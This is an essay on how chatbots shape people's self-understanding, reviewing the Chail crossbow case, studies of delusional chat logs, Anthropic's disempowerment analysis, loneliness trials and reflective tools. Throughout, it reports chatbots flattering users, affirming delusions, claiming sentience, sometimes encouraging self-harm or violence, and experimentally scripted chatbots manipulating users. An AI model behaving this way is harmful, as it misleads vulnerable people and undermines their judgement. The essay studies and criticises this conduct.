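The best-documented case of a chatbot agreeing with someone dangerous is that of Chail, a would-be assassin whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) records his messages with Sarai, his Replika companion. On 5 December, Chail told Sarai he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December, he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said it didn't think so. When he asked on 22 December whether he could go after his target sooner than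 planned, it reassured him.

But Sarai didn't give him the idea. Chail joined Replika on 2 December, more than three weeks after he bought the crossbow. The judge found that he had conceived the plan earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and had applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. Two of the three psychiatrists concluded that he was psychotic by the time of the offence, and the judge agreed. The third disagreed, but thought the supportive chatbot may have reinforced Chail's intentions. One of the other two thought Chail's loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement.

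Sarai had reassured Chail about his plan, but it also gave him a reason to abandon it. On 11 December, when Chail said that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. He later told the police that he had remembered these words while hiding in the castle grounds, and had given himself up because of them. The judge accepted that he had. Judging by the extracts that Hilliard quotes, Sarai was not consistent about what Chail should do and mostly responded warmly to whatever he had just said. He was fortunate to remember one of its better replies, and nobody should rely on that happening.

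Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years, with an order that he stay in a secure hospital until he had received the treatment he needed.

### Chat logs from nineteen users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbot logs from 19 people whose conversations showed signs of delusion. Each had been psychologically harmed by chatbots, by their own account or their family's, and many came from a support group for such users. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

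After reading samples from all the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as "the chatbot claims that others admire the user". They had another language model apply the codes to every message, and compared its decisions with their own on 560 messages. The model agreed with the majority of human raters about 78% of the time.

| What the message did | Share |
|---|---|
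| Chatbot gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarised what the user had said, to show understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presented itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claimed that other people admired the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

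Moore and colleagues count chatbots' summaries, claims of significance and reports of admiration as sycophancy, along with three other codes. They put the overall share of sycophantic messages above 70% in one part of the paper and above 80% in another. Both figures are high partly because the category is broad. It includes summaries, which counsellors also use to show clients that they have understood. Telling users that their ideas will change the world is much harder to defend, and chatbots did so in more than a third of their messages.

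Some replies were dangerous. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. The researchers also found 82 messages about violence towards others. They report that chatbots encouraged the violence in a third of these cases, though one passage in the paper gives the figure as 17%.

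The researchers accepted only people who reported harm and whose logs contained delusions, so they can't say how many users develop delusions. They had no comparison group, so they can't say whether sycophancy caused the delusions. Someone who used the same model to plan a garden may have received just as much praise and come to no harm. The researchers also had no official diagnoses, and some logs didn't cover a person's whole history with chatbots. Moore and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Moore was suitably cautious in an interview for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), saying that chatbots "encourage, or at least play a role in" such episodes.

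In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same logs to test the claim that the user leads. They examined whether a delusional message from one side made delusional messages from the other more likely, comparing a statistical model in which chatbots only echoed users with one in which each side influenced the other. The two-way model predicted the users' messages significantly better.

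A delusional message from a user made the chatbot's next message much more likely to be delusional, but this effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but took about 0.8 turns to halve, so it became the greater of the two after roughly two turns. Each side's influence on its own later messages lasted about three times as long as the chatbot's influence on the user. The strongest influence overall was of chatbots' messages on their own later ones, so a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so.

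This weakens the claim that chatbots only reflect what users bring to them, but doesn't refute it. Messages can predict one another because the user and the chatbot are discussing the same subject, and with nearly 400,000 messages even a small improvement in prediction will be statistically significant. Better evidence will be hard to get, because encouraging delusions in an experiment would be unethical.

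The logs provide little evidence about someone in Dana's position. But they show that a flattering story can grow over thousands of messages as the user and the chatbot build on what the other has said. By then, it can be hard to tell whether the story is the user's or the chatbot's.

### Praise from a fictional character

Perhaps none of this praise should count as a verdict, because users may be taking part in a kind of fiction. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), a philosophy paper from Oxford, argues that people who talk to chatbots are engaging with fictional characters, as they do in novels and video games. When the villagers in a game hail a player as the saviour of the kingdom, she may enjoy it, but she doesn't conclude that she has saved anyone. If a chatbot's praise works in the same way, it can please Dana without giving her a false belief.

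For some conversations this seems right. If Dana plays a pirate queen and the chatbot praises her courage, it is praising the character. But when she writes about ignoring her colleague, the chatbot is praising Dana herself, and the colleague is real too. Even if the chatbot speaks as a fictional character, it is commenting on an actual quarrel, and Dana may act on what it says. A simple test is whether she would treat the reply as a reason to do something outside the conversation. People don't usually treat the gratitude of villagers in a game that way.

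People can also lose track of the fiction. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study began by using a chatbot to write stories and ended up believing the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. Chail asked Sarai whether it only loved him because of its programming, and it told him it was "a robot through and through". A day later it said their love was real. One psychiatrist thought Chail always knew he was dealing with an AI, but the judge concluded that he had come to believe he was speaking to an angel through the app.

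The Oxford paper argues that, despite the comparison with fiction, the companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm. Its reason is that although they can't perfectly control what a chatbot says, they keep some control over it after release and can monitor how people use it.

### What each account objects to

If manipulation means bypassing a person's reasoning, sympathy is acceptable, and so is praise that Dana has earned. Unfounded confirmation isn't, because it exploits her wish to be right and passes for an independent judgement. She can't easily tell from the compliment that she would have received much the same one if she had behaved worse. The chatbot has no story of its own, but that doesn't excuse it, because it misrepresents how much support there is for hers. The same objection applies to harsh agreement, such as simply confirming "I always give up".

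On Klenk's account, a provider acts manipulatively if it rewards agreement without caring whether the agreement gives users any reason to think they are right. The April 2025 update comes close to this, although OpenAI was also rewarding accuracy and withdrew the update within days. Providers can no longer say that they didn't expect approval to have this effect.

Flattery is the hardest case for the endorsement view, because people tend to approve of it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the sycophantic advisers more and were keener to use them again. Christman's test requires more than approval. Dana would have to accept her view of the quarrel even after learning that the chatbot takes almost everybody's side. Some people would be embarrassed to learn this, and others would still think they had been right. Cheng and colleagues told participants in the live chats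 that the chatbot's stance had been part of the experiment, but only after collecting their ratings.

The view that self-narratives need honest partners rules out the most flattery, though often because it makes the chatbot a bad partner rather than a manipulator. Even true praise is objectionable on this view, because a partner who would agree with any version of the story adds nothing to this one. What the chatbot leaves out matters too. The other person in Dana's quarrel may have sent those messages because she felt awkward about the promotion and wanted to stay friends. A loyal friend might well take Dana's side that night, but a few days later would probably ask whether Dana had written back.

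## Whether users can tell when a conversation has misled them about themselves

Dana can reject a misleading story about herself only if something makes her suspect it. This matters most for the endorsement view, on which her considered approval determines whether a self-description is her own. If misleading conversations feel much like helpful ones, and still feel that way later, her approval proves very little. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 33 of 46 people noticed no change in their self-concept, although the average change was small and easy to miss.

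### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a chatbot might weaken people's ability to judge and act for themselves. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
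- her value judgements are inauthentic, meaning that they don't reflect her own values, or
- her actions are out of line with her values.

Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked, illustrates this with someone deciding whether to quit a job, an example that adapts easily to Dana. A chatbot might give her a wrong idea of which jobs would suit her. It might lead her to weigh titles and pay more heavily than the creative work she actually cares about. Or it might write a cover letter that emphasizes qualifications she isn't sure she has, and she might send it unchanged.

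The researchers need an account of which values are a person's own before they can call a value judgement inauthentic. They define values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations. They hold that each person has to discover these for herself, and they cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to restore people's ability to sense what mattered to them and act on it. On this view, a chatbot that replaces Dana's values with its own risks disempowering her, even if the change is meant to help her.

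This comes close to saying that everyone has a true self to find. A follower of Sartre would object that not all of Dana's values already exist for her to find. Someone who thinks people work out their values with others would ask why a friend's firm opinion helps her and a chatbot's threatens her. Sharma and colleagues partly allow for this. They say deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and disempowers people only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit their values.

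### Conversations that could do harm and conversations that did

A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. A doctor has that potential because she controls her patients' prescriptions and explains their illnesses to them, but whether she harms them depends on how she uses that position.

One Claude model filtered out conversations where the issue didn't arise, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers also had the second model look for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions someone took because of a false belief.

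| What the chatbot might distort | Mild potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, by confirming or inventing falsehoods | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgements, by making them for the user | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions, by deciding or scripting them | 1 in 47 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

Personal topics were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software. Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them.

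Some of the severe cases were about who the user was. People told Claude they were prophets, time-travellers or divine beings, and it answered with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". They then asked about bigger claims, treating each reply as independent confirmation and often citing other chatbots' answers as further evidence. Claude rarely invented things outright. More often it agreed with what users already suspected, or gave exact answers to questions nobody could answer exactly. The most common subject was what other people thought or felt, but users' own identities and abilities also came up often.

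The ratings of potential could overstate the harm. If Claude tells a woman that her partner is abusive, the rating model may count this as a risk to her judgement, but it can't establish whether he is abusive. The models also make mistakes. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

The researchers probably undercounted actual harm because they saw each conversation in isolation. They would miss anyone who sent a message, regretted it a week later and never told Claude. They detected no distorted value judgements, but this is very weak evidence that there were none, because a user would have to notice that a judgement wasn't really hers and say so in the same chat.

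### Approval and regret

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. These conversations also became more common over the period, though the researchers can't say why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, for example, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

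Some users sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had written or suggested, and later regretted it. They told Claude "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". (These phrases come from automatic summaries that protect users' privacy, so they may not be anyone's exact words.) Ratings were below average where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, which is unsurprising because regret was one of the main signs the researchers looked for. But ratings were above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and most of these users continued to hold them.

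People's ratings gave some warning when a message they sent went wrong, but no warning when they formed a mistaken belief. A message to an ex-partner gets an answer, or a painful silence, within days. Someone who has concluded that she is a prophet gets no comparable feedback, and the same may be true of someone who has concluded that offices stifle her.

Regret is also an imperfect guide, because some of it may be about how things turned out and not about whether the words were the person's own. A man whose ex-partner blocks him after reading a message Claude wrote for him has a good reason to say that it wasn't really him. If she had written back warmly, he might have felt that the same words expressed him perfectly.

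### Whether ratings mislead or people want to defer

Sharma and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the high ratings. One is that ratings reflect how people feel at the end of a chat rather than what is good for them in the long run. If so, a company that trains its model on these ratings may be teaching it to disempower people. The other is that people have a robust desire to defer and like a chatbot that lets them.

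Anthropic relies on something like the second reading when it says that users are "not being passively manipulated". Users ask "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and the chatbot answers. It's fair to point out that users start these exchanges, but someone who asks for an opinion usually wants one based on good reasons, and Dana wouldn't be asking for a guess.

It is also possible that many of the flagged conversations were simply useful. Users may have liked a plain answer because it was right.

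The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make such answers much more or less common. Choosing replies by its scores therefore didn't strongly favor whatever users' clicks reward, but it didn't protect users either.

The thumbs data can't show which reading is right, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. In a better study, researchers would first ask people, on a calm day, whether they want verdicts from a chatbot or help reaching their own. They would then randomly assign them replies like A or B and ask what they thought immediately, a month later, and after learning how the chatbot arrived at its answer. They would ask separately whether things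 had turned out well and whether the decision had felt like their own.

If ratings mislead, approval of the verdicts should fall over the month, or once people learn how little the verdicts were based on, and it should fall further than approval of the questions. If people want to defer, those who asked for verdicts should remain content even when the advice didn't work, as patients often do with a doctor who did her best. Each explanation could easily be true of some people. Interviews would also help, and Sharma and colleagues recommend them, along with following users across many conversations.

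A user's lasting approval of a conversation wouldn't fully settle whether it misled them, because the chatbot may have supplied the standards they judge it by. The users who kept both their false beliefs and their good opinion of Claude could be examples.

### A month of pleasant conversations

A French experiment shows that people can enjoy chatbot conversations that leave them worse off. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 adults took part, and those in the chatbot group rated their conversations as enjoyable. But by the end they were lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives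 than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan for the experiment, set out competing predictions. Daily chats might help people put their worries into words and get support, or encourage them to brood. They might make it easier to deal with other people, or replace contact with them. The plan also suggested that a chatbot might side with users in their quarrels and so keep grievances alive. The researchers didn't read the conversations, so they can't say how often chatbots did this.

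The effects may be small. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 0.06 standard deviations, which would be too small to notice in a friend. Loneliness also isn't a story people tell about themselves, and the participants may have described themselves just as accurately as before.

The participants in the experiment knew how lonely they felt, since they reported it themselves, but none of them could have known that the chats had contributed. The researchers could see this only by comparing thousands of them with thousands of others. Dana can't make that comparison, so if she feels flat after a month of talking to a chatbot, she can blame the promotion, the weather or her colleagues, and she may well turn to the chatbot because it is the pleasant part of her day.

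Other studies of loneliness got different results, partly because they measured it at different times. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found momentary drops in loneliness over a week of use, and users underestimated the benefit. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot relieved students' bad moods, but two weeks later only those who had texted another student felt less lonely. People can evidently underestimate or overestimate what a chatbot does for them.

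### Suggestions that feel like one's own thoughts

Influence is even harder to notice when it comes as a suggestion for finishing one's own sentence. In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, over 2,500 people took part in experiments that involved writing short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some of them had an AI tool that offered to complete their sentences, which the researchers had biased towards one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, these people's opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

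PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that roughly 30% of participants accepted none of the AI's suggested words, but their views still shifted. The suggestions also changed people's views more than the same arguments did in a plain list. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, had offered an explanation after an earlier study in which most participants also failed to notice the bias. He said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that writing with such a tool feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid".

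The researchers warned some people about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but "nothing helped", Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

These opinions were about public policy, and people's opinions of themselves may be harder to change. But suppose Dana is filling in her annual self-assessment. She types "This year I" and her software suggests "sometimes struggled to follow through". She deletes it and writes about a project she finished. If she is like the people who accepted none of the suggestions, the phrase may still affect her view of the year, even though she remembers rejecting it.

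### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Even people who notice manipulation may go along with it. Aboshi, Thomas and Moshfeghi (2025) call this the "recognition-behaviour gap" in *The ethics of psychological manipulation in adversarial conversational AI*. In one shopping experiment, people who realised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it was promoting.

In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a scripted chatbot. At ten points, the chatbot flattered them, favoured a brand, claimed human memories, slipped in topics they hadn't raised or gave careless advice. Participants could flag any message that looked manipulative, but 80% flagged none of these ten messages.

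Some participants had a cartoon dog beside the chat that barked when another AI system detected a manipulative message, named the suspected trick and asked them to think again. People who could dismiss this warning followed the chatbot's suggestions 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people without the dog. When the chatbot praised a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than its neighbour, half of the people without the dog chose it, compared with 13% of those with the dismissible warning. Yet they flagged no more messages than the others, and afterwards they didn't report noticing more manipulation. The dog may have made flagging seem unnecessary. Warnings that required a written answer and a briefing beforehand had no clear effect, though with 30 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

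Flattery was among the tricks people seldom spotted. They flagged it only 4% of the time, which suggests that few people would see anything wrong with reply B. When the chatbot paid a compliment and then made a suggestion, people followed the suggestion 77% of the time. This doesn't show that the flattery persuaded them, because the suggestion may have been a good one.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. In the study, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. For about half of the participants, the screen began to label manipulative replies after the third one. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might be influencing the reader and what aim it might serve.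 The beliefs of participants who had the labels moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the beliefs of those who didn't.

This is a much better result than the general warnings had in the autocomplete study, and the obvious difference is that these labels were specific. People can act on knowing that a particular phrase is false authority and what purpose it serves. But everyone in the experiment had a manipulative chatbot, so we can't tell whether the labels made people more discerning or just more suspicious. They might also have resisted good advice from an honest chatbot with the same labels.

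The labels were also more accurate than any real product's could be, because the researchers' software took them from the chatbot's own plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics by reading 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model's labels scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against theirs. If people who study manipulation have trouble agreeing on which replies contain it, Dana can't be expected to spot it on a bad evening.

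### Disclosure, delay and the judgement of friends

An ordinary provider may have no hidden aim to disclose. But after reply B, Dana doesn't know how little the chatbot had to go on, and the reply could have included a sentence such as "You've told me four words about yourself, so this is a guess." Unlike a general notice that chatbots make mistakes, this sentence is specific to the reply Dana is reading. Neither requires anyone to detect manipulation. Researchers haven't tested this kind of disclosure on self-descriptions in any of these experiments, so it is only a reasonable bet. If a chatbot takes nearly everyone's side, its provider could disclose that too, though Dana might believe it and still feel that the chatbot was right in her case.

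A chatbot could easily ask Dana a month later whether she still thinks the description fits and whether she would make the same decision again. Sharma and colleagues suggest similar regular check-ins, like those between people. These questions should reveal regrets that users never come back to report, but they would reveal few false beliefs, because people who have adopted them tend to stay pleased with the conversation. It would be better if someone other than the provider asked, since a company that depends on Dana's subscription has a reason to word the questions to get favorable answers.

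Friends are more likely to catch a false belief, since they can disagree with something that Dana feels sure of. Researchers could ask a friend of each participant to describe her before and after a month of chats, without telling the friend which chatbot she had used. If Dana now calls herself a free spirit and her friend still describes someone who trains in the rain and hates changing plans, one of them is missing something. It might be the friend, particularly if Dana hasn't mentioned that she is unhappy at work, but they can at least discuss the disagreement.

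This check is weakest for the people who most need it. About a quarter of the users who relied heavily on Claude had no working support from other people, because those people were absent or estranged, or because the user had rejected their help. The French participants had friends and relatives but saw less of them during the month, so there were fewer chances for someone to tell them they seemed different.

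Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows "the seed" of the idea is his. This habit doesn't depend on noticing anything. Before she opens the app, Dana could write a few lines about what happened at work and why she left the course. If she remembers things differently a month later, she won't know from the note which version is right, but she will know that her story has changed.

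## When guided reflection with a chatbot improves self-understanding

The note Dana writes before she opens the app is already a tool for reflection, but she gets no reply to it. People who build reflective chatbots hope that a reply would help her understand more than the note alone does. Testing this requires some idea of what it means to understand oneself better.

### What would count as success

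Dana could reasonably want four things from a better account of herself:

- **Accuracy.** It fits what she does, including what other people see her do. If she decides that she finishes things she cares about, her running friend should recognise the description.
- **Coherence.** It makes sense of the course, the promotion and the half-marathon together, without a special excuse for each.
- **Ownership.** She regards it as her own conclusion and can explain how she reached it.
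- **Lasting approval.** She still accepts it weeks later, when her mood has changed and she knows how the tool works.

None of these is enough alone. The users who told Claude they were prophets had a coherent story that felt like their own. A personality test might describe Dana accurately without meaning anything to her.

Feeling better is different from understanding yourself better. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. According to Nepal and colleagues, it was the first such trial, and it reported changes in patients' symptoms. The researchers monitored the conversations for safety but didn't systematically analyse them. Relief from depression is a good reason to use a chatbot, but it doesn't show that patients described themselves more accurately afterwards. Better self-understanding can even make someone feel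 worse, as when she realises she has been unfair to her sister.

### Questions without advice

The simplest design resembles reply A. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* describes a chatbot that acknowledges what a person writes, asks for detail when an answer is vague, and then asks questions meant to help the person see the stressful situation differently. Its instructions forbid it to give advice or suggest a new interpretation. The 2026 feasibility study examines how people find using such a chatbot, a preliminary question to whether it works better than doing the exercise on paper.

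In most research on reflective chatbots, users say they feel engaged and reflect more deeply, but the studies tend to be short and small, with nothing to compare the chatbot to. An exception is the trial by Soh and colleagues that produced the conversations Nepal and colleagues later analysed. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. In one condition they talked with GPT-4o, and in the other they filled in a plain online form that asked nearly the same questions. The researchers ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national US sample, of whom 224 finished.

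Daily surveys suggested that the programme helped in both formats. In the larger study, though, people who had talked to the chatbot were slightly less committed to a career path afterwards than people who had filled in the form. They also identified less with their choice, had more doubts and felt less purpose in life. But they were more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options. These differences were all small, with standardised coefficients of 0.04 to 0.08 for most outcomes and 0.13 for the wider exploration.

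The trial's closest measure of ownership was how much people identified with their choice, and the form did a little better on it. But more doubt isn't necessarily a failure, since someone who was about to study law to please her parents may have been right to become less committed. Nobody checked whether the plans suited the people who made them.

The transcripts suggest a reason for the difference. The form asked for each decision once, whereas the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and those it pressed most had the most doubts afterward. Nepal and colleagues think this pressure is the likeliest explanation, since people tend to be less committed to a choice they were pushed into. But the chatbot would repeat more questions to people who were already hesitant, so their doubts may have caused the pressure. Flattery wasn't linked to any outcome, although the chatbot praised people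 so often that there may have been too little variation to reveal an effect.

Chatbot users' plans also tended to sound firmer by the end of a session, even though these users finished the programme less committed than the people who filled in forms. A designer who read only the transcripts would have thought the chatbot was helping people settle on a plan.

Reply A's questions might therefore help Dana about as much if she read them from a card beside her bed. But they could still nudge her values, just as Rahman and colleagues' chatbot nudged its users' values without recommending anything.

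*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate the effect of the questions from that of the chatbot. Some participants talk with a neutral chatbot for seven minutes, others answer the same kinds of questions in writing, and a third group watches an irrelevant video. The subject is public policy, but researchers could use the same design to study how people describe themselves.

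### Rewriting a person's own story

Other tools do the reinterpreting for the user. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that rewrites first-person accounts of stressful experiences to be more constructive, keeping them in the first person. The tool draws on cognitive reframing, a technique in which a therapist helps someone question a harsh thought and find a more balanced one.

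In the summer of 2024, twenty-eight people, all but one of them graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience for 10 to 15 minutes. GPT-4o then listed the writer's thoughts and feelings, looked for distortions such as all-or-nothing thinking, and questioned them. Next it proposed alternatives, identified the writer's values and rewrote the text. Participants rated their own text first and then the rewrite, which was the only part of GPT-4o's output they saw.

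| Measure | Average change | People who changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| "This text represents my aspired self" (1–5) | +0.61 | 15 of 28 |
| "This text represents my current self" (1–5) | −1.29 | 19 of 28 |
| "I identify this text as my own writing" (1–5) | −1.93 | 22 of 28 |
| Negative emotions (1–5) | −0.61 | 17 of 28 |
| Intensity of the main emotion (1–10) | −1.39 | 21 of 28 |

The first two rows could describe either growth or estrangement. Carl Rogers linked well-being to a good fit between who someone is and who she wants to be, and a picture of the person she wants to be may help her move towards it. One participant said the text made her feel she had embraced a way of thinking that would help her become who she wanted to be. But another compared reading the text to watching himself act in a television drama, and a third said it made him feel inadequate because he couldn't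 take the steps expected of him.

Fifteen people found the new text closer to their aspired self, and 19 found it further from their current self. The averages don't show how many people felt both, but these counts mean it was at least six and at most 15.

The instructions told GPT-4o to make the text more positive and motivating, so it isn't surprising that the result sounded more like an aspiration. People who said the text was less their own writing were correct, because GPT-4o had written it, but their answers don't show whether they felt they had lost their story. There was no comparison group, so the fall in negative emotions could partly be due to writing about the problem and then taking a break from it.

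The ratings also apply to a text at only one moment. Someone who writes "I run three times a week" on New Year's Eve is describing an aspired self, and by March the sentence may or may not be true. A rewritten story leads to growth if the person later lives more like it and still accepts it. Yang and colleagues didn't follow up, so we can't distinguish growth from estrangement in their study, though both probably occurred.

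### What people changed in the rewritten stories

After the ratings, participants could highlight, delete or edit the new text while explaining what they were doing. Some corrections were factual, as when the tool misread parts of one participant's account of spending five hours with someone. Others concerned style, such as a tone one participant would never use or advice another found stale.

In the most revealing edit, a participant wanted to soften the tool's statement that they committed to embracing a unique identity and values. The participant explained that committing is hard and that the sentence was too certain to say out loud. Saying "I commit" sincerely means taking something on as well as describing yourself. If the tool turned Dana's message into "I've left some things unfinished, but I'm committed to following through", it would be making a promise in her name.

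Other objections were that the tool had smoothed over difficulties. One woman wanted to keep the worry she had felt until the last moment, but the rewrite reduced her story to a happy ending and lost "all the jagged parts". A man whose visa prevented him from visiting his family read that he could find ways to stay connected, and called it empty talk. His distress came from a real restriction that a kinder interpretation couldn't remove.

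Participants disagreed about suggestions written in the first person. Some said they felt like their own thoughts. Others felt that the tool was putting words in their mouths, and one asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Several would have accepted the same idea more readily if the tool had addressed them as "you". This makes sense, because Dana can disagree with "you finished the half-marathon, so 'always' may be too strong", but a finished paragraph in her own voice makes it look as though she has already agreed.

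Nobody rated the text again after editing it, so we don't know whether correcting the story restored people's sense of ownership. If it did, the problem would lie mainly in presenting the story as finished. Another study gives a reason for caution. Users of DiaryMate, a tool that helps people write diary sentences, adopted the model's emotional framing in place of their own. People may therefore feel that a text is their own because they have corrected it, or because they have stopped noticing where it came from.

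### A conversation among parts of the self

*InnerPond* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool based on the theory that a self consists of several positions that talk to and influence one another. Dana's wish for promotion and her dread of another rejection could be two such positions, each with its own voice. The tool adapts a therapy in which clients choose stones to represent parts of themselves, arrange them, name them and speak for each one.

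The researchers studied 17 young adults in South Korea who were deciding between two careers. A language model used their answers about personality, values and career plans to generate about ten voices for each person, with names like "Myself, Seeking Stability". Each voice appeared as a lotus leaf on a pond. During a two-hour session, participants could edit, delete, add or move leaves, question one voice alone or listen to two argue. The team dropped an early design, a debate arena, because it implied that one voice had to win.

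Nine participants kept every leaf, and the others mostly deleted one or two. Twelve added leaves of their own. One man wrote "Myself, Believing in Myself" to balance a generated voice expressing anxiety about being ordinary. A doctoral student objected that the tool made her sound as if she craved prestige, when she merely thought being a professor was an honourable job.

Unfamiliar voices were sometimes the most useful. One participant didn't recognise a voice called "Myself, Drained by Socializing", but kept it because it appeared on the pond with the same weight as the others and made her think again. Another argued with a voice that said he lacked expertise, and gradually decided that he had been anxious about this without noticing.

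Jeon and colleagues treat such moments as chances for deeper reflection, but they could equally be cases of suggestion. A voice that stays in character and keeps making its point may persuade someone of an anxiety he didn't have. Researchers could test this by including a few voices generated from another participant's answers, without telling participants. If people came to recognise those voices as their own too, their recognition would be weak evidence of self-understanding.

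Sixteen participants gave interviews two weeks later. One realised that fear of the job market had led her to apply for jobs she didn't want. The man who had added the encouraging leaf said the session had made his indecisiveness obvious to him, and that a professor later told him the same thing. The professor's comment is the closest any participant came to having someone else check whether an insight was accurate.

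The interviews suggest that some people found a more coherent account of themselves and still valued it two weeks later. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much of this came from the talking leaves. Two hours in a quiet, dimly lit room with an attentive interviewer would help many people think about their careers even without the leaves. Jeon and colleagues built the tool to explore a design, not to measure its effectiveness. Participants who weren't used to introspection struggled to start conversations, and a few found the negative voices repetitive and exhausting.

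### Copies of the user and imagined future selves

A chatbot can also imitate the user as a whole. In *Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 180 adults first comforted a fictional friend, which gave the system a sample of how they wrote and supported people. Everyone then discussed a worry of their own for about ten minutes. One group talked to a chatbot with an ordinary counsellor's persona, the second to a copy of themselves that posed as their future self, and the third to a copy that also used their ways of comforting others. In principle, the third version lets Dana receive the kindness she would show to a friend.

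The researchers measured engagement, or how emotionally involving and suitable people found the conversation. The counsellor group averaged 23.35 points and the two copy groups together averaged 22.44, with no significant difference between the conditions. The copies did better than the counsellor only among the 64 people who found them believable, who averaged about 25, so the other 56 must have averaged about 19.

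Comparing only the believers with the whole counsellor group biases the result in the copies' favour, because the counsellor group still included its sceptics. Some people doubted their copy because they thought too little of themselves. One participant understood the appeal of a wise future self but wrote, "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person." The design may therefore not work for some of the people who most need help.

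Making the copy more realistic might not solve this. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 mental health professionals and six potential users, describes one of the main risks as a copy reinforcing a person's negative beliefs about herself. A faithful copy of Dana on the night of the promotion would agree that she always gives up, while a much kinder copy might not sound like her.

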